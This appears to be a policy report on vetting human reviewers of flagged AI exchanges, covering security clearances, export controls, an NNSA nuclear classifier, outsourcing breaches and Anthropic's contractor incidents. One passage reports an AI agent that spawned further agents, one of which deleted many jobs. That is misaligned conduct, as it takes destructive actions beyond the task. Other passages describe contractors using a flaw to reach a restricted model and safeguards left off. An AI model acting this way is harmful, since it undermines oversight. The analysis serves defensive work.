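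Contractors' staff, the better comparison for an AI company, wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that DCSA's latest average waits are 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. In Top Secret cases, the investigation takes 97 days and the decision on whether to grant clearance takes another 126. Earlier figures, in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), were lower, but DCSA calculated them from only the fastest 90% of cases.

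| Cases | Method | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies, January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
| Contractors, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Contractors, latest figures | All cases | 243 days | 197 days |

From April to June 2026, high-risk investigations took 67 days on average for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all cases, which implies that the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found errors in the official statistics for one quarter of 2024 and found that the statistics left out time at the start of the process.

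About 80% of workers undergoing federal vetting start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though the underlying data are incomplete. Starting work does not by itself entitle anyone to see classified information. A contractor's employee who needs it early must get a temporary clearance, which only US citizens can hold and which normally lasts no more than a year.

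### Preferring a clearance and requiring one

In April 2026 the staffing agency Mondo advertised for a remote contractor to review flagged content and label examples for training classifiers for an unnamed client. The advert, *Enforcement Operations Specialist* (2026), offered $100 to $110 an hour and required experience with chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or explosive threats, especially chemical ones. An "active or prior security clearance" was desirable but not required. Applicants needed permission to work in the United States, but the advert did not require citizenship.

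This client counted a clearance in an applicant's favour, as it would a relevant degree, but could still hire a chemist who had never held a clearance. A clearance suggests that someone has handled secrets and once passed a government check, although Peter Williams had worked for an intelligence agency before he stole and sold exploits.

A role legally requires a clearance if the person doing it has to see classified information, and the employer cannot make an exception for a good candidate. The requirement also affects government agencies. The cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

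Some review work at AI companies could fall under the same rule. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a service for US national-security agencies whose staff work with classified information. The company's February risk report lists a separate assessment of whether a Claude Gov model based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dangerous goals of its own. If a Claude Gov user enters classified text and a classifier flags the exchange, any human reviewer needs a clearance at the right level, so an uncleared toxicologist could not lawfully read it even if the company had vetted them thoroughly.

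### Export controls on what a reviewer reads

US law can also restrict unclassified information according to the reader's nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which covers any release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Separate and stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover technical data about weapons.

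Suppose a French chemist on the review team opens a flagged answer that explains how to build export-controlled chemical equipment. If the answer counts as controlled technology, the company may have needed a deemed-export licence before the chemist read it. Companies can release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but none of these exceptions covers Chinese nationals, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The US government's policy is to deny ITAR applications for Chinese nationals. Each application for a deemed-export licence covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

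It is unsettled whether a model's answer can be controlled technology. Legal scholars writing in Just Security argue that it can be, depending on what it contains, and that a test of a model's chemical, biological or cyber abilities could release controlled information to whoever runs it. They do not discuss review queues, but a reviewer who opens an answer receives the same information as the person running such a test, so their theory, if it is right, should apply to reviewers too.

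The export regulations exempt material that is already public, so a textbook explanation should be safe to show to anyone. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not a release. A foreign reviewer would therefore not trigger the rule just by having permission to open the queue.

A company can't always know which rules apply to an answer in a review queue until someone reads it. The company could give that first reading to a US citizen or to software. The tiered design described earlier also helps, because a foreign first reader who sees only a masked protocol receives little that the law could control.

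Defence and semiconductor companies have dealt with deemed exports for decades by writing *technology control plans*, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. A proposal in Just Security would have AI companies do the same, and also log what employees ask a model and what it answers. Ordinary access logs record which files people open, but a model can generate controlled information that no file contains. Vetting would depend on a person's access and would examine contacts as well as nationality, such as regular travel to a country of concern or continuing business ties there.

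### The licence requirement of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government applied these controls to whole models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its most advanced models at the time. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that traced the order to a US company's warning. Researchers had apparently found a way past the safeguards to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws.

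Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26 a second letter exempted the company's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 the department lifted the whole requirement in a letter that specifically included deemed exports, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

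The order's legal basis was doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting people use software remotely is not an export if the company hands over no technology or source code. Someone who uses Claude over the internet sees its answers but not its parameters. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers (distillation), so access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule already exempts the machine-readable form of software, from which engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lifting the order did not settle whether it was lawful, and the government could make the same demand about another model.

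The order concerned access to models and did not require a licence to read exchanges that a classifier had already flagged. It could still have disrupted reviewing, since a foreign reviewer who relied on one of the two models to summarise exchanges would have lost that tool. While the models were off for everyone, they also produced no new customer exchanges to review.

### Nuclear secrets without a government author

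US nuclear weapons information is classified without an official having to decide that it should be, unlike most classified information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *Restricted Data* as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and certain data on nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

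In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing a private writer's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had drawn on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows it to restrict information that private citizens work out for themselves.

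A weapon design that a model pieces together from published physics would raise much the same legal question as the magazine article. The Act is worded broadly enough to cover the model's answer, but whether it does is unsettled. Even if the law were clear, a reviewer would have trouble applying it. Someone without a clearance may be unable to tell a correct design from a plausible mistake. A cleared expert could, but confirming that the design would work might itself reveal a secret, and telling an uncleared colleague that it would work could be a crime.

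### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, avoided some of these problems. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they built a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency knew which questions should cause alarm, but it couldn't fully explain why because some of its reasons were classified. Anthropic had real conversations to test a classifier on, but it couldn't simply hand them over because it had to protect its users' privacy.

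NNSA staff first spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to learn what the models would reveal. They then wrote a list of indicators that a conversation might concern weapons development, and kept it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier without needing to know the secrets behind each indicator.

Anthropic and the NNSA still had to check that the classifier worked. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two organizations repeated the process. Because no user had written the prompts, the agency's experts could read them without seeing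 anyone's private conversation.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons, whereas real weapons conversations are rare. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, which would mean about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80. It would also wrongly flag 20,000 out of a million harmless nuclear conversations.

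The classifier did raise false alarms in use. Anthropic had started running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing Claude with dangerous prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because nobody had written the red-teamers' prompts to suit the classifier, but Anthropic does not say how many of these prompts there were or how many the classifier missed.

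The project shows that people with classified knowledge don't always have to read flagged conversations. Its method works best for designing and testing a classifier. If a real user obtained what looked like a working weapon design, Anthropic's uncleared staff might be unable to judge it, and the NNSA would have to see the conversation to do so. Anthropic would then have to disclose the conversation or act without an expert's judgment.

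Synthetic prompts could be just as useful in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is unclassified. Outside virologists could help test a classifier without learning what users had asked or how the model had answered. A company could also recruit them from any country, as long as the prompts contained no export-controlled information.

### What a citizens-only team would lose

People who are not US citizens cannot hold a US security clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the nearest substitute, a limited access authorization. This authorization goes no higher than Secret, never covers Restricted Data, and applies to a single project, ending when the project does. The government grants it only in rare cases, when someone has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. A company that insisted on cleared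 reviewers would therefore exclude almost all foreign experts.

A citizens-only rule could seriously reduce the expertise available to a review team. According to an estimate cited in Just Security, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The figure overstates the share such a rule would exclude, because it includes people who have since become citizens. It also covers AI researchers rather than virologists or weapons chemists. But people who can judge a virology protocol are already scarce, and some of them will be foreign nationals.

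In the review team described earlier, five specialists each check 40 difficult exchanges a month, for a total of 200. If the company removes two of them because they are not citizens, the other three must check about 67 each or leave 80 unread. At the hypothetical rate of one malicious person in 10,000, this lowers the chance of having a malicious specialist only from 0.05% to 0.03%. That reduction seems too small to justify the lost review capacity unless the two non-citizens pose a much higher risk than the hypothetical rate implies. They might, for example if a foreign government could threaten their relatives at home, but citizens can also have vulnerable relatives abroad.

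Requiring clearances can also exclude reviewers with useful language skills and local knowledge. AI translation can make most conversations readable, but a reviewer who grew up speaking the language may notice a euphemism or recognise an institution. In the chikungunya case, the clue was a military research institute, which a reviewer who knows the country's universities and armed forces is more likely to spot. Plenty of US citizens have this knowledge, but a company that accepts only cleared people has fewer of them to choose from.

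For most biology and cyber exchanges, a company can vet citizens and foreigners to the same standard and check separately for export-controlled content. It needs cleared citizens to review Restricted Data and cleared staff to review other classified material. Nuclear exchanges are rare, so a few cleared people or an arrangement with the NNSA might be enough.

The government could also help with vetting without granting clearances. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with AI companies, and lists personnel vetting as one way they could help. Government vetting help could get around a problem with California law, which lets job applicants request a copy of certain background reports that an employer commissions. One witness told the US Senate that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should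 not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. Under the arrangement suggested in Just Security, the government would keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation on access. A rejected reviewer might then never learn the reason, and so could not correct a mistake.

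## Outsourced reviewers and data contractors

Most of the checks described so far assume that an AI company chooses its own reviewers. If it hires an outsourcing firm instead, that firm recruits, trains and supervises the people who read the exchanges, and the company may not know their names. Data contractors usually work through such firms too.

### Why companies outsource

People suing TaskUs, a Texas firm that handles customer support for technology companies, say its entry-level staff in India earn an average of about $4,000 to $6,000 a year. Comparable work in the United States pays about $43,000, according to the complaint quoted in cryptonewz's *8 Shocking Claims from Coinbase Data Breach Lawsuit*. TaskUs's clients don't save the whole difference, because they also pay for the firm's managers, offices and profit.

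A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. Doing this in ten languages takes about 50 people, even if there is little to review at night. An outsourcing firm can share these people among several clients, or use offices in different time zones so that fewer of them work at night.

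Outsourcing firms can also add reviewers quickly. If a new model produces twice as many flagged exchanges as the last one, a firm with trained moderators can reassign some of them sooner than the AI company could hire its own. The client can end the work just as quickly. In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama said it would lay off 1,108 workers in Kenya because Meta had ended a large contract for moderation and data labelling, as Nzomo (2026) reported for The Kenya Wall Street.

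### What the client no longer controls

The outsourcing firm usually vets the reviewers, and it has a commercial reason to do this quickly because it earns nothing from an unfilled position. To find out how good the checks are, a client has to ask the firm or inspect its records. Subcontracting makes this harder because, if the firm fills some positions with freelancers or another company's staff, a list of its own employees will not include everyone who can open the review queue.

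Turnover increases the number of people who have seen the material, even if the team stays the same size. Suppose a queue has 100 seats. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces them, about 130 people will have worked on the queue after three years. If half leave each year, the total is 250, which nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them is malicious. The client pays for 100 seats in both cases, so it may not notice the difference unless it asks for the names of everyone who has worked on the queue.

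A contractor may also work for several rival companies. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) lists Google, Meta and Microsoft as clients of Sama, which was then OpenAI's outsourcing partner in Kenya. Someone who reviews exchanges for two AI companies can learn which dangerous questions one model answers and the other refuses. A break-in at such a contractor can expose all its clients.

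Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in 2026 that may have exposed company and user data, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The hackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. The stolen material may also have included the methods AI companies use to train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. These accounts describe personal data and trade secrets, not hazardous answers, but a vendor that stored such answers could have lost them in the same way.

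The breach also exposed a drawback of vetting through a vendor, which is that the vendor's files on workers can be stolen. Within weeks, workers filed at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor, the Wall Street Journal reported (Bindley, 2026). One alleged that the company had gathered background checks on applicants and shared them with partners in violation of federal regulations. Plaintiffs also objected that it monitored contractors' computers and passed the data to clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A careful AI company would want its vendor to do background checks and some monitoring, but a thief could learn from the resulting files who works on dangerous material and perhaps who has money troubles.

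### Moderation firms and specialist vendors

Mass outsourcing firms such as Teleperformance mostly need people who read the right language and can apply a client's rules quickly. Specialist vendors supply people with subject expertise. Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to law, and the staffing agency Mondo advertised for a reviewer with experience of chemical or biological threats.

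Mondo offered $100 to $110 an hour, whereas Sama paid the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI between $1.32 and $2 an hour in 2021 and 2022, according to Quartz. At Mondo's rate, a full-time reviewer would earn more than $200,000 a year, so an AI company hires such people for knowledge it lacks or needs only occasionally, not to save money. A virologist who wouldn't leave a university post might agree to check protocols for five hours a week.

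The table below compares the two kinds of supplier. It is mostly inference, because AI companies publish so little about their reviewers.

| | Mass outsourcing firm | Specialist vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recruit | Someone who knows the language and can learn the rules | A chemist, biologist or cyber investigator |
| People with access | Hundreds or thousands | A few, or a few dozen |
| What a malicious worker could do | Copy an answer and pass it on | Check the answer, correct it and perhaps use it |
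| Exposure to bribery | A small sum may be worth months of pay | The sum would have to be larger, but so is what the briber gets |
| Suitable work | First review of masked exchanges | Single technical questions |

Some data vendors recruit experts for one project and large numbers of general workers for another, so a vendor's name may not indicate which kind of worker it supplies. The client may impose the same checks on both groups, but checks that are adequate for someone who compares two poems are too weak for a chemist who tries to get weapons advice out of a model.

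### Sama's work for OpenAI

In the best-known case of outsourced reading for an AI company, OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a tool that would detect toxic text. It sent tens of thousands of lines of text to Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled them. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers earned less than $2 an hour, in an investigation quoted in Die Zeit's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). A Sama spokesperson later gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74.

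The material included descriptions of murder, rape and child abuse. Workers who petitioned for an investigation said that nobody had adequately warned them about the content and that psychological support was inadequate or absent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama said it offered counselling. Workers told Time that their productivity targets made it hard to attend counselling sessions, and two said they could get only group sessions.

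Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early. By then it had begun another project for OpenAI that involved collecting graphic images, some of them illegal. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication for the illegal images, according to BigDATAwire. With dangerous chemistry, a vague request for "realistic" examples could lead a vendor's staff to collect working methods in the mistaken belief that the client had asked for them.

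The text was mostly distressing rather than useful to an attacker, so the case is weak evidence about leaks. The end of the project is more relevant, because one worker, Richard Mathenge, described being left without an income while dealing with serious trauma. Trouble at work contributed to 20 of the 83 thefts of US defence material described earlier. A company that abruptly drops a team of reviewers may therefore give some of them a grievance just as it loses the ability to monitor them.

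### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents to hand over customers' records. The criminals wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. The theft exposed the data of almost 70,000 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported in Fortune that it could cost the company up to $400 million.

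Coinbase confirmed the bribery, but TaskUs's role is less certain because accounts of it come from press investigations and lawsuits. TaskUs had handled customer service for Coinbase since 2017, and its agents in Indore, India, typically earned $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center linked to $400 million Coinbase data*. Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase's Customer Service Provider Sued Over Data Breach* (2025) reported that customers sued TaskUs in May 2025, alleging that it had negligently failed to protect their data.

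According to Fortune (2025), an amended complaint in September 2025 alleged that a TaskUs employee in Indore began stealing Social Security numbers, bank details and other confidential data in September 2024 and agreed to sell them to the hackers. Coinbase had dated the incident to December 2024. If the complaint is right, the theft began about three months earlier, and about eight months before the public heard of it.

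Low pay makes bribery cheaper. A $5,000 bribe is roughly a year's salary for an Indian support agent, by the plaintiffs' figures, but about six weeks' salary for an American one. Review queues can contain material worth much more. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new way around its safeguards, which is seven and a half to eleven years of the Indian salary. A criminal might offer far less for a bypass that a reviewer had seen and still tempt the reviewer. But good pay doesn't guarantee honesty, as Peter Williams was a general manager when he sold his employer's exploits.

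The agents needed to see customers' records to do their jobs, so a need-to-know rule could not have kept them out altogether. A limit on how many records each agent opened might have helped. An agent who deals with 50 customers a day would take 1,400 working days to see 70,000 records, so anyone collecting them much faster than that should stand out. Such a limit would be less useful for flagged exchanges, because one working protocol from a reviewer's own caseload could be all a buyer wants.

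### Anthropic's contractors without biology filters

Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Like other AI companies, it pays vendors for workers who help train and test its models. An online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Anthropic*, says these workers choose the best of several answers, evaluate safety, and attack the model to find weaknesses. They do this on what Anthropic calls its human-feedback platforms.

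In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, or about 2,660 each on average. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

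Anthropic traced the failure to a software flag intended only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no exchange from these platforms could reach a reviewer through the usual route. To find out what the contractors had asked, someone would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to be its label for the less sophisticated attackers it considers, who would try to make known weapons instead of inventing new ones. Anthropic also wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a job as a red-teamer would have been enough. Red-teamers have a reason to ask dangerous questions,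 so a malicious one would have looked much like an honest one.

At the invented rate used earlier, about five of the 50,000 would be malicious. The flag affected only the classifiers, so these five would still have faced any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. But Anthropic considered the classifiers a necessary second barrier for the public, and they were missing for all 50,000 strangers.

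During the same months, Anthropic was limiting its customers' exemptions from these classifiers to people who needed them. There were five times as many contractors as people its largest known customer arrangement could exempt, and nobody had assessed whether any of the contractors needed unfiltered answers. Some had a use for unfiltered answers, because it is harder to test whether the model would have refused on its own when a classifier blocks the dangerous answer. Contractors doing ordinary tasks, such as comparing two cover letters, did not need them.

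Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. A later AI scan of the transcripts, followed by staff reading, found no clearly concerning misuse, but it found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Most conversations were short, and Anthropic believes serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

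The second argument is weaker than the first. The blog thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case a single answer could help a great deal. Lewis and colleagues' comparison with a puzzle supports this objection. Short conversations do not rule out a long project either. A contractor who logged in every day could have asked one question at a time, and someone reading each transcript separately might not have connected the questions.

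Still, nothing suggests that anyone did this. A malicious contractor would have had to discover that the biology filters were off, and testing them with a dangerous question would have left a transcript linked to the contractor's account. Having to get hired first would also deter many people who want to build a weapon.

Anthropic nevertheless retroactively raised its February rating of the relevant risk from "very low" to "low", because its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". According to ai.rud.is, the correction applies to chemical and biological weapons of known types. The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts harmfully of its own accord, from "very low" to "low", but it did so because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

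The classifiers were turned on in April 2026. Anthropic also had the old transcripts searched, corrected the earlier rating, and published the failure, partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. Turning on the classifiers was the right thing to fix first because they protect against a malicious contractor even if the vendor's vetting is poor. They don't help with work that requires unfiltered answers, where vetting remains the main protection.

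Anthropic concluded that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. The blogger at thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and would now suspect that someone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had just found a route where they were not running. Outsiders have been poorly placed to look for such routes. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of its risk reports but had not requested one for August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of the report, but its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered only misalignment and was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the text.

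### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

A second incident on the same platforms involved deliberate rule-breaking. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which found that a handful of data labellers supplied by its vendors had used a security flaw to get a key that let them run its models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to a small group of organisations because of its ability to find security flaws in software.

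The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks. The biology classifiers were not running on this route either. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain the model's parameters or any customer data, or enter the company's core networks.

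The exposure lasted for weeks because Anthropic did not discover it on its own, though its ninety-minute response was fast. The contractors came close to being able to use a model without safeguards, which is the most dangerous kind of access in the earlier ranking. Their jobs were supposed to give them much less access.

After reviewing the logs, Anthropic judged the risk to be low. Thezvi agrees that a weapons project was unlikely and worries more about distillation, which would have required a few people to collect a great many answers. Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if it uses roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the model trained on them measurably better at high-risk tasks.

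The same month, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord group had used Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for Anthropic as a third-party contractor, and the group had also benefited from information that hackers took from Mercor. The group had apparently not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

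The month, the model and the involvement of a vendor match the incident in the *Risk Report*. But none of the accounts identifies the two as the same event, and Anthropic's account describes contractors at data-labelling vendors, not a chat group. They may be one incident, or two that happened within weeks of each other.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised by Bloomberg's story. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, so he thought thousands of people probably had access and a leak was almost bound to happen. The same reasoning applies to a review team of thousands, although most reviewers would have far less to leak.

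### In-house staff or a controlled vendor

None of the people in these cases enforced an AI company's rules against misuse. Sama's workers labelled text to train a detector, Coinbase's agents answered customers, and Anthropic's contractors produced or rated exchanges. The cases are good evidence of how outsourcing can weaken vetting and supervision, but poor evidence of how often an outsourced reviewer would leak a flagged exchange, because nobody has published a case of that happening. Mondo's advert, however, shows that at least one client was willing to hire an outside contractor for enforcement work in chemistry and biology.

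The main argument for keeping hazardous queues in-house is that the company can see more about its reviewers. It can meet applicants in person and check their documents itself. It can compare a reviewer's access log with what the reviewer's manager has noticed, and end access on the day someone resigns. With outsourcing, this information might be split between the contractor and the client. In-house review also avoids having a second company store the material. Microsoft already limits human review of flagged exchanges on Azure to its own authorised employees.

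But a company may also fail to monitor people it employs directly. The *Risk Report* also describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored automatically. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, one of which deleted a large number of other jobs, and the deletions were how anyone found out, according to ai.rud.is. The flag that disabled the biology classifiers was also Anthropic's own mistake, and the classifiers would still have been off if the contractors had been employees.

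A good vendor can keep a few toxicologists on call for several AI companies, none of which has enough work to employ one full time. It can also run a supervised room without phones, day and night, and split the cost among its clients. Smaller companies benefit most, because they would otherwise have to choose between an unqualified reader and none at all. But the vendor's specialists would see the worst exchanges from several companies, so one malicious specialist or one break-in could do more damage.

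How well such an arrangement works depends on the contract and on whether the client checks that the vendor follows it. AI companies do not publish their contracts for reviewers, so the terms below are inferred from the failures they might have prevented.

| Contract term | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The client approves each person by name, and the firm may not subcontract without consent | Vendors whose screening could not stop an unsophisticated attacker |
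| Staff work only on the client's system, and the firm keeps no copies | The training file that TikTok's moderators described; the theft of data from Mercor |
| A written list of what staff may collect and what they must not | The illegal images that Sama gathered for OpenAI |
| A limit on how many files each person can open | The bulk theft of Coinbase customers' records |
| Minimum pay, and a safe way to report a bribe | The bribery of support agents |
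| The firm reports every departure the same day | Accounts that outlast the job |
| No work for a rival on the same subject | One person who sees several companies' weak points |
| The client can inspect without notice and send test requests | Controls that exist only on paper |

A rule against specialists working for rivals would remove much of the saving from sharing them, and it could be impossible to apply in a field with only a few dozen suitable people. The company might have to accept that a toxicologist works for two rivals and make sure that neither lets the toxicologist see how a user got past the safeguards.

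An inspector who read the vendors' hiring files could have told Anthropic that the screening was weak, but would have missed the absent classifiers, because that fault lay on Anthropic's side. A simple weekly test could have found it. Someone could have logged in as an ordinary contractor and sent a prompt that should trigger the biology classifier but reveals nothing dangerous. If the answer came back unblocked, or the review queue had no record of the prompt, Anthropic would have known about the fault within days instead of eleven months.

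A contract also cannot undo a leak. Coinbase can try to recover money from the people who caused its losses, but no payment from a vendor would make up for an attack with a contagious pathogen, and a vendor facing a claim that large would probably go bankrupt before paying it. Liability clauses may persuade a vendor to take vetting seriously, but the client would be unwise to rely on them for the most dangerous material.

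Cost is a poor reason to outsource review of the dangerous material, because so few people need to see it. In the tiered team described earlier, 40 of the 47 staff are first readers, who see the user's request with the dangerous passages masked. An outsourcing firm could supply all 40, who would cover most of the languages and night shifts. The five specialists and two investigators could be employees, or named experts from a specialist vendor who work on the AI company's own system. However, if a request itself contains the dangerous idea and the software fails to mask it, an outsourced first reader will see it before anyone has decided who should.

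## Letting AI systems read first

A company can reduce the risk from its reviewers, whether employed or outsourced, by giving them less to read. Classifiers already process exchanges before people read them. A slower, more capable model can then dismiss false alarms, summarise the remaining exchanges without the dangerous details, and pass on only the cases it can't settle.

If AI reads flagged exchanges first, people may read fewer exchanges, or the exchanges they read may contain less hazardous text. Suppose classifiers flag 1,000 exchanges, each with one dangerous passage. If AI decides 900 cases and people read the other 100 exchanges in full, they see 100 dangerous passages. They also see 100 if AI decides no cases but masks 900 of the passages, although they then have 1,000 exchanges to read. The first method saves far more work, but no person reviews the 900 cases that AI decides.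 With the second, a person judges every case and is more likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

### From a flag to a human reader

The numbers in this example are invented, but AI companies say they use each step. Classifiers flag 10,000 exchanges in a month. A stronger model rereads each one with the conversation around it, scores how dangerous it looks, and closes 8,000 that are plainly harmless, such as a student's question about how a toxin affects the body. Software groups the other 2,000 into 600 cases by account, linking accounts that share a payment card or use nearly identical wording. In 500 of these cases, the safeguards had blocked the answer and the user never tried again, so the system keeps a record and does nothing more. Human reviewers receive the other 100, with a summary of each.

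Grouping is worth doing because separate readers might miss the pattern, even though it does not remove any hazardous text and can show one reader more pieces of a project.

The summary has to leave out whatever an attacker could use. In the case of the invented user whose laboratory procedure kept failing until the model corrected it, the summary could safely include the fact that the user was working with a dangerous pathogen and that the model found the fault and gave exact conditions for fixing it. It should not include the correction itself, which fits in one sentence and would make the summary as dangerous as the full answer and quicker to read. A second model should therefore check summaries for operational detail before anyone opens them.

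### Clio and its successor

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, its first well-known tool for learning from conversations without people reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such tools, explains the steps. A model condenses each conversation into a short description, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops small groups, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations. The model then summarises each remaining group, and an automated auditor grades the summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. The original paper, *Clio* (2024), acknowledges that personal details might survive several of these stages, especially if the stages fail in related ways.

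These steps are meant to protect the user's privacy, not to contain a hazard. The auditor checks for names and places, so a summary that contained a working method could still get the top score. Dropping small groups would also hide a lone attacker, the person a misuse team most wants to find.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and shares some of its results with outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each received summaries based on about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the summaries and failed.

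Anthropic's staff read every summary before releasing it. They shared most of those that described misuse but redacted the ones that explained how users had got around the safeguards. So the automated steps had let through some information about bypasses, which can be among the most valuable material in a review queue. Staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the summaries in each study, some of them because of privacy or quality problems rather than bypasses.

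The summaries can also make users look worse than they are. Anthropic warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. For example, a summary may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none, so Anthropic recommends allowing it to answer that there is nothing notable.

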